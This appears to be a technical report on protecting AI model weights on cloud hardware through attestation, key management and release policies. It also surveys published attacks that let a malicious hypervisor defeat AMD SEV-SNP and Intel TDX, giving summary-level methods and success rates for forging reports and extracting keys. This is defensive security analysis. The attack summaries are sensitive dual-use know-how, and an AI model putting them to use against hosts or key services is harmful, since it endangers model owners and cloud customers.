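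An owner that uses every major cloud may need to trust root certificates from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon and Google. Each company releases fixes on its own schedule, and each host decides when to install them. The virtual firmware can also differ between hosts, so the same owner software may need different approved values on each cloud. With three versions of the owner's software, four platforms and two acceptable firmware versions on each, there are 24 combinations to approve.

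A common policy can still ask the same questions everywhere:

- Is the chip genuine, and are its certificates still valid?
- Is debugging off, and is the accelerator in its protected mode?
- Is the software on the owner's approved list?
- Does the firmware include the fixes for all serious known flaws?
- Does the report contain the nonce that the verifier just sent?

Each platform then needs its own translator to find the answers in its reports. *C8s* shows this is feasible for AMD and Intel processors, with or without NVIDIA GPUs. But a common policy can't make the answers equally reliable, since Amazon both designs its Nitro System and hosts the machines that use it. The policy should therefore record whose signature each verdict relies on.

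### From an approved measurement to safe code

A matching measurement shows that the machine started the approved software. The owner still has to establish that this software does not leak the weights, starting with an audit of the source code. Auditors trace the weights from decryption onward and look for any way the weights could end up in a log, a crash file or an outgoing message.

The program that runs could differ from the source code the auditors read. Someone who controls the computer that builds the program can add malicious code without changing the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that the tools for building SGX software (SGX is an earlier Intel TEE) arrived over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

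Reproducible builds let two parties check that a program was built from a given source. Each party builds the program separately and they compare the results, which should be identical bit for bit. Compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image must all be reproducible. If any stage is not, analysts can examine the finished program and compare it with the source, though this is slower and they may overlook a small change. Minimal images make every method easier because there is less code to read and rebuild.

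CENSUS rebuilt Intel's program for signing TDX reports, and the hash matched Intel's. It also noticed that the build script could reuse an old environment and produce a different result. In April 2025, Intel offered no way to reproduce the measurement of the TDX module, which keeps the hypervisor out of the protected virtual machine. Google let customers verify its virtual firmware but did not publish the source code. Most of NVIDIA's GPU security software is also closed-source, according to Gu and colleagues.

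A transparency log addresses the separate risk that an insider at the owner's company quietly adds a malicious version to the approved list. The log is a record that anyone can add to but nobody can alter unnoticed. If the verifier accepts only measurements that appear in the log, an attacker has to leave a public trace, and auditors can ask which source code each entry came from. Somebody has to read the log, because it does not block bad entries by itself.

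### What a passing report does not prove

As Cohere acknowledges, attestation can't show that code is free of flaws. For example, Gu and colleagues confirmed in tests that the H100's protected mode leaves some control data readable by the host. The firmware was working as NVIDIA had built it, so checking its measurements would not have revealed this.

A report also does not show where the machine is or who can open it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that a server in a guarded data centre and one in an attacker's workshop can produce equally valid reports. This matters because someone with physical access may be able to extract the keys that sign reports.

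### Tying a machine to a known data centre

Google has the simplest remedy in use. Every Intel processor with TDX has a unique identifier, which appears in the certificate that accompanies its reports. Google keeps a public registry of the processors it owns, so a verifier can look up the identifier with a single request. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to check an individual virtual machine's origin as well. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, has added the registry check to its verification software, though it would prefer a scheme that any host could adopt.

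Intel is developing Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the host signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. The verifier compares the processor's identifier in that statement with the one in the attestation report. The work is still at an early stage. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a draft format, published in July. The first version of Intel's tool extracts the identifiers that such statements need (Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*).

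Rezabek and colleagues go further and also check the host's software. Their design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server's board, with a certificate from the cloud company. On a whole rented machine, it works as follows:

1. The TPM records measurements of the host's operating system and hypervisor as the machine starts.
2. A signing key becomes usable only if those measurements match an approved state.
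3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key into its own report, which Intel's hardware signs.
4. The verifier checks both sets of evidence and confirms that they agree.

The design is meant to catch a host that runs the virtual machine in one place and forwards the TPM's part of the check to an honest machine elsewhere. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved that the design resists such attacks if its assumptions hold, including that the cloud company does not tamper with its own hardware. The design needs registers that SEV-SNP lacks, so it does not yet work on AMD processors.

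None of these schemes tracks a machine continuously. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, note that a dishonest data-centre operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building, and the server would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the cloud company updated its records. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing and network measurements to reject false claims about location, without help from the host or chip maker. Proving that a machine is where it is claimed to be is harder than rejecting a false claim.

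These schemes help a model owner most against a reseller that secretly moves work to a cheaper site or a thief who impersonates a reputable cloud. They do little against the cloud company itself, which keeps the registry and signs the endorsements.

### An urgent fix that reaches two of three clouds

In a hypothetical case, a model owner divides its service equally among clouds A, B and C. A chip maker announces a flaw that lets anyone who controls the hypervisor read protected memory. A and B install the fix within two days, but C needs another ten. Until then, the owner must either refuse C's machines or accept a known flaw.

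If A and B normally run at 80% of capacity, they can absorb half of C's work. The other half, a sixth of the whole service, would stop. If that outage costs $3 million a day, refusing C for ten days costs $30 million. If a theft of the weights would cost $10 billion, accepting the flaw is cheaper only if it raises the chance of theft over those ten days by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, so the owner should look at who could use the flaw, which here means C's administrators and anyone who had broken into their systems. An owner that already trusted those administrators to read the machines' memory loses little by waiting. But if the owner chose C only because the hardware was supposed to keep them out, the flaw removes the reason for using C, and the owner should refuse it.

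To refuse C, the owner has to reject new machines and also shut down those already running, which passed their checks before the announcement and still hold decrypted weights. A policy of checking only at start-up would not shut them down.

The owner could also move its newest model to A and B and leave an older, less valuable one on C. Any exception for the old firmware should cover only processors already on the owner's list for C, because a general exception would also allow a thief's unpatched machine. The exception should expire on the day C has promised the fix, and C's attestation reports will show whether its machines are running the new firmware.

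If the flaw also exposes the keys that sign those reports, the owner should make no exception, because an attacker could then forge a passing report for any machine.

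## Storing the keys and releasing them to approved machines

A machine that passes its checks still needs a key to read the weights. The model owner has to decide where to keep that key and who may change the rules for releasing it. A mistake in either decision can let a thief obtain the key and bypass the TEE by decrypting a stored copy of the weights on any computer.

### Envelope encryption

Model owners commonly protect weights with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The owner can store the encrypted ("wrapped") data key next to the encrypted weights, because a thief can use neither without the wrapping key, which stays in the key management system.

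The KMS does little work because it decrypts only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The machine that runs the model decrypts the weights, which can take up more than a terabyte for a frontier model.

Large key management services (KMSs) store wrapping keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that use a key without revealing it. AWS says that its HSMs decrypt a key only in their own working memory, for the few milliseconds an operation takes, and that the unencrypted key never leaves the HSM. A thief therefore has no key file to copy. However, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, access to the weights then depends on the KMS's policy rather than on knowing the key, so a thief can try to change the policy.

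These measures don't protect copies that the owner never encrypted. Unless the owner trained the model inside a TEE, the owner's storage contains unencrypted weights when training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of the riskiest models destroy those copies after preparing the encrypted ones, because any that remain are an easier target.

### How a machine receives the key

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works as follows:

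1. The host starts the owner's program in a TEE, and the program copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The program creates a temporary key pair. Anything encrypted with the public key can be opened only with the private key, which stays inside the TEE.
3. The hardware includes the public key in its attestation report and signs the report.
4. The program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the report and the wrapped data key.
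5. The KMS verifies the report, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host carries all this traffic, so it can copy the reply but can't decrypt it. The public key has to be inside the signed report. Otherwise, a dishonest host could attach its own public key to a genuine report and receive a data key it could read.

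Microsoft's cloud uses a similar sequence. Azure Key Vault encrypts the released key with the receiving TEE's public key, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*. The customer sets the release policy when creating the key, as Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes delivering the weights themselves as an encrypted container image that a machine can open only after attestation. Red Hat was still developing this with the open-source project Tinfoil.

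Software bugs can defeat the sequence. If the KMS checks signatures incorrectly, it may give the data key to a malicious program. If the program in the TEE fails to check the KMS's certificate, the host may be able to intercept and alter the messages between them.

### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three placements.

| Placement | Advantage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
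| The host's key service, in the model owner's account | Often has built-in support for releasing keys to TEEs | The host can use the keys, and so can anyone who takes over the account and edits the policy |
| A system that the model owner runs elsewhere | The host and the owner's cloud administrators cannot edit its policy | Requests cross an outside network; the owner must protect the keys and verify attestation reports itself |
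| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Difficult to build; a break-in to the TEE exposes the key as well as the weights |

The host's own key management service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic show how it can fail on Amazon's cloud. Someone who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them, and edit the key's policy to let themselves decrypt. A hardware security module (HSM) does not prevent this, because the altered policy authorizes the request.

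The host is also a threat in this arrangement because it has physical and network access to the key service and could bypass the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that the owner can no longer be sure that the host can't read the weights. An owner could reasonably accept this if it worries only about outside hackers, but not if it is defending against the host's executives.

A KMS that the owner runs itself removes both of these weaknesses. But it also has administrators who can edit the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic go too far when they write that it eliminates the risk of a thief doing so. They warn in the same guide that anyone who can edit a decryption policy can in effect decrypt the weights. One system may also hold the keys for every cloud, so a break-in there could do more damage than a break-in to one cloud account. If the owner rents a machine for the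 KMS from another cloud company, it has to trust that company too.

The KMS can instead run inside the TEE, where it generates the key and never releases it. Some TEEs make this hard because they have no permanent storage and no way to recreate the same secret after a restart. One solution is to keep a TEE running at all times with the keys in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would erase them.

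Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring this third placement for SL4 and SL5. They say RAND calls for a key that the TEE itself generates and stores, which neither of the other placements provides. But the same passage also calls for a TEE that resists physical attacks, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are designed to withstand. Moving the key into today's TEEs would therefore meet one condition for SL4 but not the other. It would also put the key in the host's building, within reach of the host's technicians.

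### One stolen account and three clouds

Suppose a model owner runs its newest model on clouds A and B and an older model on cloud C. Each cloud stores an encrypted copy of its model and runs the model in TEEs. A thief takes over the owner's administrator account at C, which can read C's storage and edit C's key policies but has no power at A or B.

| Where the keys are | Older model stored at C | Newest model stored at A and B |
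|---|---|---|
| Each cloud's own key service, with separate keys | Exposed | Safe |
| C's key service, with one key for all three clouds | Exposed | Exposed if the thief also obtains an encrypted copy |
| The owner's own KMS, outside all three clouds | The thief can take the encrypted file but not open it | Safe |
| Inside the TEEs at each cloud | The thief can take the encrypted file but not open it | Safe |

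The running copies stay protected in every case, as long as the TEEs work and the approved software has no flaw the thief can exploit. With separate keys in each cloud's service, the owner loses only the older model. If C had been running the newest model, the owner would have lost that model instead, and the separate keys at A and B would not have helped.

However, a thief who takes over an administrator account on the owner's own KMS could release the keys for both models. The thief would still need an encrypted copy, but the owner shouldn't rely on that, because encrypted files are often kept in storage with weaker protection. Keeping the keys inside the TEEs would protect against this account as well.

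If the attacker is cloud C itself, the first two rows stay the same, because C can use its own key service. In the other two rows, C would have to break into the TEE.

### Separate keys and shared control

An owner should use a different key for each model version and each cloud. If one key protects everything, a thief who gets it can decrypt every copy. A single key can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough for this limit to matter in practice.

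Separate keys for each version help more, because the key to an old model can't open a new one. Separate keys for each cloud help less when every cloud runs the same model, but they let the owner stop using one cloud without disturbing the others and make it easier to tell which cloud a suspicious request came from. Using both means maintaining more policies, since four versions on five clouds need 20 keys.

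No single administrator should be able to change a release policy. RAND already calls for several people to approve access to weights at SL3, and changing the policy can grant that access. The rule also has to cover the list of approved measurements, because someone could add a malicious program to that list without changing the rest of the policy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the roles by default, so whoever controls key release does not administer the servers or virtual machines. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so the owner needs its own procedures for that threat.

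Every key request should leave a record in a log that the requester can't edit. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for records of attestation and key release that contain no keys, weights or customer data. Owners can compare these records with the list of machines they started. If a release doesn't match a machine on that list, they should investigate immediately, although the weights may already have been stolen by then.

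For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when an approved machine needs to decrypt the weights. A thief with a stolen password then has less time to use it. This suits a model that the owner rarely loads, but works poorly for a large public service. A site that ran 7,000 copies and restarted each one once a month would need a key about every six minutes, so the KMS would hardly ever be offline.

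### Replacing and revoking keys

Rotation means replacing a key, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Replacing the wrapping key is quick, since the KMS only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again. If the data key has leaked, a new wrapping key does not help, because the old data key still decrypts the weights. The owner has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key and replace the files on every cloud that used the old one.

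Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who copied the old encrypted file can keep it until there is a way to decrypt it, such as a later break-in at the KMS or a powerful quantum computer. To prevent a break-in from exposing the file, the owner must destroy every key that can unwrap the old data key. AWS imposes a waiting period before it deletes a key, 30 days by default, but nobody can use the key during that time.

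Revoking a key does not recall weights that a machine has already decrypted. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, a disabled wrapping key stops working almost at once, but data keys it has already unwrapped are unaffected until they need to be unwrapped again. In AWS's example, when an encrypted disk is attached to a virtual machine, Amazon's hardware stores the unwrapped data key and uses it without contacting the KMS, so the disk can keep working for months after the wrapping key is disabled.

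Inference servers behave similarly. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says that decryption should fail when a machine starts if the model's key has been disabled. A server that already has the weights in memory can keep answering requests until someone shuts it down, and a thief who has copied the decrypted weights doesn't need the key.

Revocation is still worthwhile because it prevents more machines from decrypting the weights. The owner should have an emergency procedure that disables the key and shuts down the running machines at the same time. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for a documented authority to stop key release, an audit record, and a way to recover. Someone with that authority needs to be available even at night, or the approval rules that slow down a thief will also delay the response.

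The owner also has to stop retired programs with known flaws from obtaining keys. If it uses each host's key service, it must update the policy on every cloud separately, and if it misses one, an attacker could use a retired program to obtain keys there.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, for running proprietary models on virtual machines that a customer operates. The customer's staff control the servers, so the model owner faces much the same problem as with a cloud company. NVIDIA's *Introduction* presents the design as a way for customers to keep their data on their own machines while the model owner keeps control of the weights.

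The model owner builds and signs the virtual machine's software, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The customer starts the virtual machine with the approved software and GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a key broker (the part of the KMS that handles requests) then confirms who is asking and that the virtual machine passed its checks before releasing the key into it.

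NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* notes that after a software update, somebody must approve the new measurements before the KMS releases production keys. The same applies when the customer updates the server's firmware. If the customer installs an update without warning, the model might not restart.

The design places the keys in an "on-prem" KMS. If the customer administers that KMS, only a software policy prevents the customer from using the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic identified this weakness in KMSs controlled by a party other than the model owner. In NVIDIA's worked example, the security company Fortanix supplies both the verifier and the KMS. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* assigns the key policy to the model owner and leaves infrastructure and availability to the customer. A model owner should also ask who has administrator access to the KMS.

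NVIDIA recommends testing the system with a harmless sample key before using a real one. An approved machine should receive the sample, but a machine with altered software, expired certificates or a GPU outside its protected mode should not. If the KMS is unavailable, the model should stay encrypted.

NVIDIA's most detailed example is small for a frontier model. It uses Dell servers, each with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs that have about 760 gibibytes of memory in total, roughly half the size of Kimi K3's weights. NVIDIA also lists support for larger GPUs. The architecture does not cover side channels, physical attacks or flaws in the inference software, so it does not protect against a customer who opens the server and tampers with its hardware.

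### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, released an open standard for the same problem in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that the manifest protects the model from customers, while existing confidential AI protects customers from the model. NVIDIA's architecture was already intended to provide both protections.

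Siddique explains the design in more detail in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian, which runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The key service keeps its own record of trusted manifests. Without that record, a thief could write a new manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it as genuine.

The manifest also addresses part of the revocation problem. The program in the TEE must renew its permission at set intervals, and if a renewal fails, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. Siddique cautions that this needs a suitable time source, and that a status change in the Python software does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The scheme also relies on the approved program to erase the key, and it has no effect on copies of the weights that have already left the TEE.

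OPAQUE's public demonstration tests the logic of these rules but not the hardware protection. It runs the key service and the protected program together in one Python process, without a TEE or real weights, using synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the service released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite passed. They cover signatures, key release, later renewals and models derived from the original. The tests use synthetic certificates for the processor evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Siddique describes the run as a self-test rather than independent certification.

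OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That would be better evidence, but a model owner should repeat the test on the machines it plans to use, because the specification is still a preview and the hardware results come from the vendor. Even a successful test would leave a problem that OPAQUE acknowledges, which is that the key service can't distinguish a chip's signatures from those of an attacker who has extracted its signing key.

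## Attacks on trusted execution environments through software

Since 2023, researchers have found many ways for someone who controls the hypervisor to defeat a trusted execution environment. Using only software, they have logged in to protected virtual machines, read their memory and forged the attestation reports that a key management system relies on. Most of these attacks target AMD's SEV-SNP, and none involved extracting a frontier model's weights.

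### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this research is usually the host, or an intruder with the host's administrator powers. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's design, AMD assumes a malicious hypervisor can pause, resume and move a virtual machine, send it interrupts and control its devices. Some attacks also need control of the server's start-up firmware, which a host normally has. An outsider would first have to gain these powers, for example by breaking out of a shared server, as SemiAnalysis's testers did at some neoclouds.

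AMD has sold three generations of server processors with SEV-SNP: Zen 3 (EPYC 7003, or Milan), Zen 4 (mainly EPYC 9004, or Genoa) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9005, or Turin).

### Failures of isolation and integrity checks

CacheWarp, published in 2023, was the first attack to break SEV-SNP's integrity protection through software alone. It let a malicious hypervisor make a virtual machine use out-of-date data. Within six seconds, the researchers recovered a full RSA private key, which a server can use to prove its identity. They also bypassed the password check on a remote login service. AMD mitigated the flaw on Zen 3 by updating the microcode, the replaceable low-level code inside a processor, and fixed it in Zen 4.

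A different flaw had similar consequences on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, showed that a malicious hypervisor could corrupt a virtual machine's stack pointer, which programs use to find their working data and the place to continue. They demonstrated four results:

- an RSA-2048 private key, from 49 of 100 attempts that each took under a tenth of a second
- a remote login without the password, in 7 of 10 attempts
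- full administrator rights for an ordinary user, in 16 of 20 attempts
- control of the operating system's kernel, in all 10 attempts

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw as low severity on one version of the standard scale and medium on another, with no loss of confidentiality on either. These ratings describe the immediate effect, a corrupted stack pointer. The administrator rights an attacker can gain through the flaw matter more to a model owner, because they let the attacker read anything the virtual machine's software can read.

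In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed RMPocalypse, an attack on the way AMD's security processor sets up and enforces isolation. It corrupted the table that records who owns each page of memory. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists all three processor generations as affected. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101419* (2025) rates this flaw as low severity too, although the table keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory.

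The next two attacks went further by interfering with the connections inside the chip. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) let an attacker read and write a victim's memory at will and forge its attestation report. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) forged reports and switched on debug mode in running virtual machines, which allows the hypervisor to request decrypted memory. The attack worked every time, took 1 to 25 milliseconds, and required no prior knowledge of the victim. *BREAKFAST* describes both attacks as examples of a wider class, and proposes changes to AMD's architecture as well as fixes for the individual flaws.

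Intel's TDX has fewer published breaks of this kind, but that is weak evidence that it is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent checks and gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The website for the later attack, *BreakFAST* (2026), leaves open whether Intel's chips have similar flaws. Zhang and colleagues did test one Intel processor for an equivalent of the flaw they had discovered, and found none.

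*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes two other flaws in TDX that could leak information from the TDX module, the Intel program that keeps the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. One involves a malicious virtual machine on the same server, and the other involves functions that the host calls. Intel's advisories for both describe possible disclosure of information rather than a demonstrated theft.

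### Interrupts and start-up data

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop what it is doing and deal with something else. A hypervisor has to send interrupts to virtual machines for routine tasks such as passing on network traffic. Heckler (2024) showed that unexpected interrupts could change values inside protected virtual machines and divert the software running in them. The attack affected both SEV-SNP and TDX. A related attack, WeSee, used a type of interrupt specific to SEV-SNP to leak data and insert code. Zhang and colleagues report that both attacks now have mitigations.

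When a virtual machine starts, the host also supplies it with tables that describe the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious host used such tables to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel. The static boot measurements did not cover the tables, so they could not reveal the change. An owner's list of approved measurements is therefore incomplete unless it covers everything the host can supply at start-up, or the software blocks instructions from those tables.

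### Failures of firmware signing

In February 2025, AMD disclosed that its processors did not properly check signatures on microcode updates, a flaw it rated as high severity. Google researchers had found that someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine. Microcode is part of the trusted computing base, so an attacker who can replace it doesn't need a flaw in the owner's software.

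Shen and Qin found a problem on Zen 3 that is harder to repair. AMD gives each firmware version its own key for signing attestation reports. Old firmware should not be able to derive the keys of newer versions, so that a verifier can reliably identify and reject it. With their MilanLaunchy attack, Shen and Qin used outdated firmware to run their own code on the security processor of an EPYC 7413. A second attack, BadFuse, extracted the secret from which the chip derives all these keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

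AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) notes that firmware since 2021 blocks the first attack. AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on that older flaw. This reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts the host to keep its firmware up to date, but it doesn't help an owner defending against the host, which can install the old firmware.

### Leaks through timing and encrypted memory

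A side channel can reveal information even when every isolation check works. TDXdown (2024) showed that a hypervisor could make a TDX virtual machine run one instruction at a time (single-stepping) and count its instructions. Intel's design is meant to prevent this because such detailed observation can reveal which path a program takes. TDXploit (2025) introduced new ways to single-step and to observe the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs share.

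TDXRay (2026) applied this kind of observation to a language model. Researchers from UC San Diego, Google and the German research centre CISPA reconstructed users' prompts word for word from the tokenizer's memory accesses. The tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so the locations it reads depend on what the user wrote. The attack is a serious breach of privacy, but it did not reveal the model's weights.

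Encrypted memory can also leak information through a ciphertext side channel. SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address into the same block, so a hypervisor that watches the encrypted memory can notice when a value repeats. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, studies the memory encryption of Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, and discusses related design flaws across the major TEEs.

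*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used ciphertext side channels against neural networks inside AMD's SEV, comes closest to weight theft. The goal was to recover weights that reproduce the model's behavior, though they need not match the originals. Researchers who later compared such attacks classed the method as applicable to any kind of neural network, but that refers to the range of model designs and does not show that the attack works on a model with a trillion parameters.

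Other attacks recovered the program or the architecture. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) showed that a malicious hypervisor could recover WebAssembly code from SEV-SNP virtual machines. *DNN Latency Sequencing* extracted neural network architectures from Intel's older SGX. Another group used the behaviour of the matrix unit in Intel processors to infer how many of a network's weights were zero.

### NVIDIA accelerators and their links

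There is less public evidence on accelerators. Gu and colleagues list earlier research on NVIDIA GPUs that found leaks through caches, weak separation between users of a divided GPU, and ways to insert code. They list no theft of weights from a GPU in its protected mode. They also note that earlier researchers reconstructed models by observing unencrypted traffic between the processor and GPU, which encryption now makes harder.

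Because the virtual machine configures its GPU, attacks on the main processor's TEE can endanger the GPU too. Separately, Hopper does not encrypt the links between GPUs, so an owner using several of them has to trust whoever controls the connecting hardware and its software. A lack of published attacks on these links does not show that they are secure.

### Results since October 2025 and the vendors' fixes

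The table lists the recent attacks that a chip maker has addressed in a bulletin, advisory or security brief. None of them requires physical access.

| Attack and disclosure | Target | Access needed | What it gained | Measured success | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | SEV-SNP on Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Loss of memory integrity | Researchers demonstrated it | Bulletin and firmware updates |
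| StackWarp, January 2026 | SEV-SNP, shown on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor, with two threads sharing a core | RSA key, login, administrator rights, kernel control | 49%, 70%, 80% and 100% | Microcode in July 2025; firmware from June to December |
| TDX module flaws, described February 2026 | Some TDX modules | A malicious virtual machine for one, host functions for the other | Possible leak of information | Potential leak only | Intel advisories |
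| Fabricked, April 2026 | SEV-SNP; AMD names some Zen 5 products but lists fixes for all three generations | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Memory access, forged reports | Working end-to-end attacks | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST, May 2026 | SEV-SNP on EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor | Forged reports, debug mode | 100% | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
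| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | SEV-SNP on EPYC 7413 (Zen 3) | Host control and the ability to install old firmware | Root secret, forged reports for any version | Full extraction | AMD says 2021 firmware blocks the first; no action on the second |

AMD's dates are for when it gave fixes to server makers, not when clouds installed them. AMD told Zhang and colleagues that its customers had received the microcode before the disclosure, but it did not say which clouds had applied it. The owner of the weights has to ask each cloud provider whether it has done so and check the answer against attestation reports.

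### What these results mean for weights

Several of the attacks recovered only small keys, which are much easier to leak than weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a side channel leaks one byte per second without errors. It would reveal a 32-byte data key in about half a minute but take around 49,000 years to leak the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights. Even at a million bytes per second, leaking the weights would take 18 days. A slow leak therefore threatens the weights mainly by exposing the keys that protect them.

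This limit does not apply to an attack that compromises the whole virtual machine. An intruder with administrator rights can use the owner's software to reach the weights, and a forged attestation report may cause a KMS to send the data key to a machine the attacker controls. Fabricked, BreakFAST and StackWarp are therefore more worrying than HyperTheft for an owner of frontier weights, even though only HyperTheft targeted weights directly.

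HyperTheft's result may not apply to frontier models. Frontier weights are mostly held in the accelerator's memory, whereas HyperTheft exploited the main processor's encrypted memory. A large model's weights are also spread over several accelerators, so an attacker would have to reconstruct far more weights from far more observations. An approximate copy might be useless if small errors accumulate over a long answer.

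Timing also reveals little about the values of the weights, because multiplying ordinary weight matrices involves much the same sequence of memory accesses whatever values they contain. The sequence does depend on the size and order of the matrices, so attacks that leak a model's architecture could carry over to large models more easily than attacks that leak its weights.

Some designs save time by keeping only part of a language model in the TEE and disguising the rest. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a vulnerability in a common version of this approach that reuses a fixed secret to speed up the cryptography. An owner of valuable weights should keep the whole model in protected memory, especially since full protection now reduces speed by only a few percent.

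### How fast each host must patch

Hosts can usually install a fix before the public learns of the flaw. AMD finished releasing its main server fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST in mid-December 2025, four and five months, respectively, before it published the bulletins. StackWarp's microcode was available six months before disclosure. An owner therefore has little reason to grant a host a long grace period that begins on publication day. A contract should instead count the host's deadline from the day the chip maker releases the fix to its customers.

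Server makers can use up much of that time. AMD released its first fixes for the microcode signature flaw in December 2024, and TechPowerUp (2025) reported that the researchers would withhold full details until 5 March to give organisations time to prepare. AMD did not add Zen 5 to the list of affected products until April. The server maker MiTAC Computing dated its notice 10 June (*Security Center*), almost six months after AMD's first fixes. Some of MiTAC's customers may have received updates earlier, but a host can't install a firmware package its server maker has not prepared.

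Restarts further delay fixes. A host can load some microcode fixes while a server runs, but on several AMD generations it must already have installed a recent enough firmware package. Otherwise, it has to take the server out of service first. Hosts also have to patch flaws between the well-known attacks. In February 2026, AMD (2026) published another batch found by its own and outside audits, including one with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

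### Refusing old firmware

The owner can enforce patching by setting minimum firmware versions in its attestation policy. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum value for each processor family. For StackWarp, AMD added a fuller set of values to its bulletin six weeks after disclosure, so an owner that read only the first version could have missed them.

The BreakFAST fix is harder to verify because AMD (2026) removed the attestation values from its bulletin in September, four months after publication, without giving a reason in the revision note. The same firmware packages fix Fabricked, so an owner could require Fabricked's values as a stopgap. The owner should ask AMD whether those values also prove that the BreakFAST fix is active, and should obtain separate evidence from the host until AMD answers.

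Requiring a minimum version is not enough for Zen 3 because BadFuse lets an attacker forge the version. An owner that distrusts its host should not release keys to any Zen 3 machine. A registry of known processors would block forged reports from chips outside the host's fleet, but the host could still attack a chip in the registry.

### Dedicated machines and code that leaks less

Renting whole machines stops other customers from sharing a processor core or its cache with the model, but the host can still attack if it runs the hypervisor. The researchers who discovered StackWarp recommended turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core, until the fix is installed. The model's owner can check whether it is off through SEV-SNP's attestation report. Removing the host's hypervisor prevents more attacks, but the host may still control the start-up firmware.

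A small software image also helps. StackWarp's login attack needed a remote login service inside the virtual machine, and its attack to gain administrator rights needed the `sudo` program. An inference server can run without either. Processors can check a program's return addresses against a protected copy, which would have stopped StackWarp's kernel attack but not the one on `sudo`.

Developers of cryptographic software write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. The code that handles the owner's data key should meet that standard, and should erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights. Machine-learning libraries receive less scrutiny for such dependence. A survey of popular frameworks found widespread use of activation functions (the simple operations between layers) whose memory accesses depend on their input. For code that developers can't easily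 rewrite, *Obelix* (2025) proposes dynamic obfuscation, which disguises a program's behaviour as it runs.

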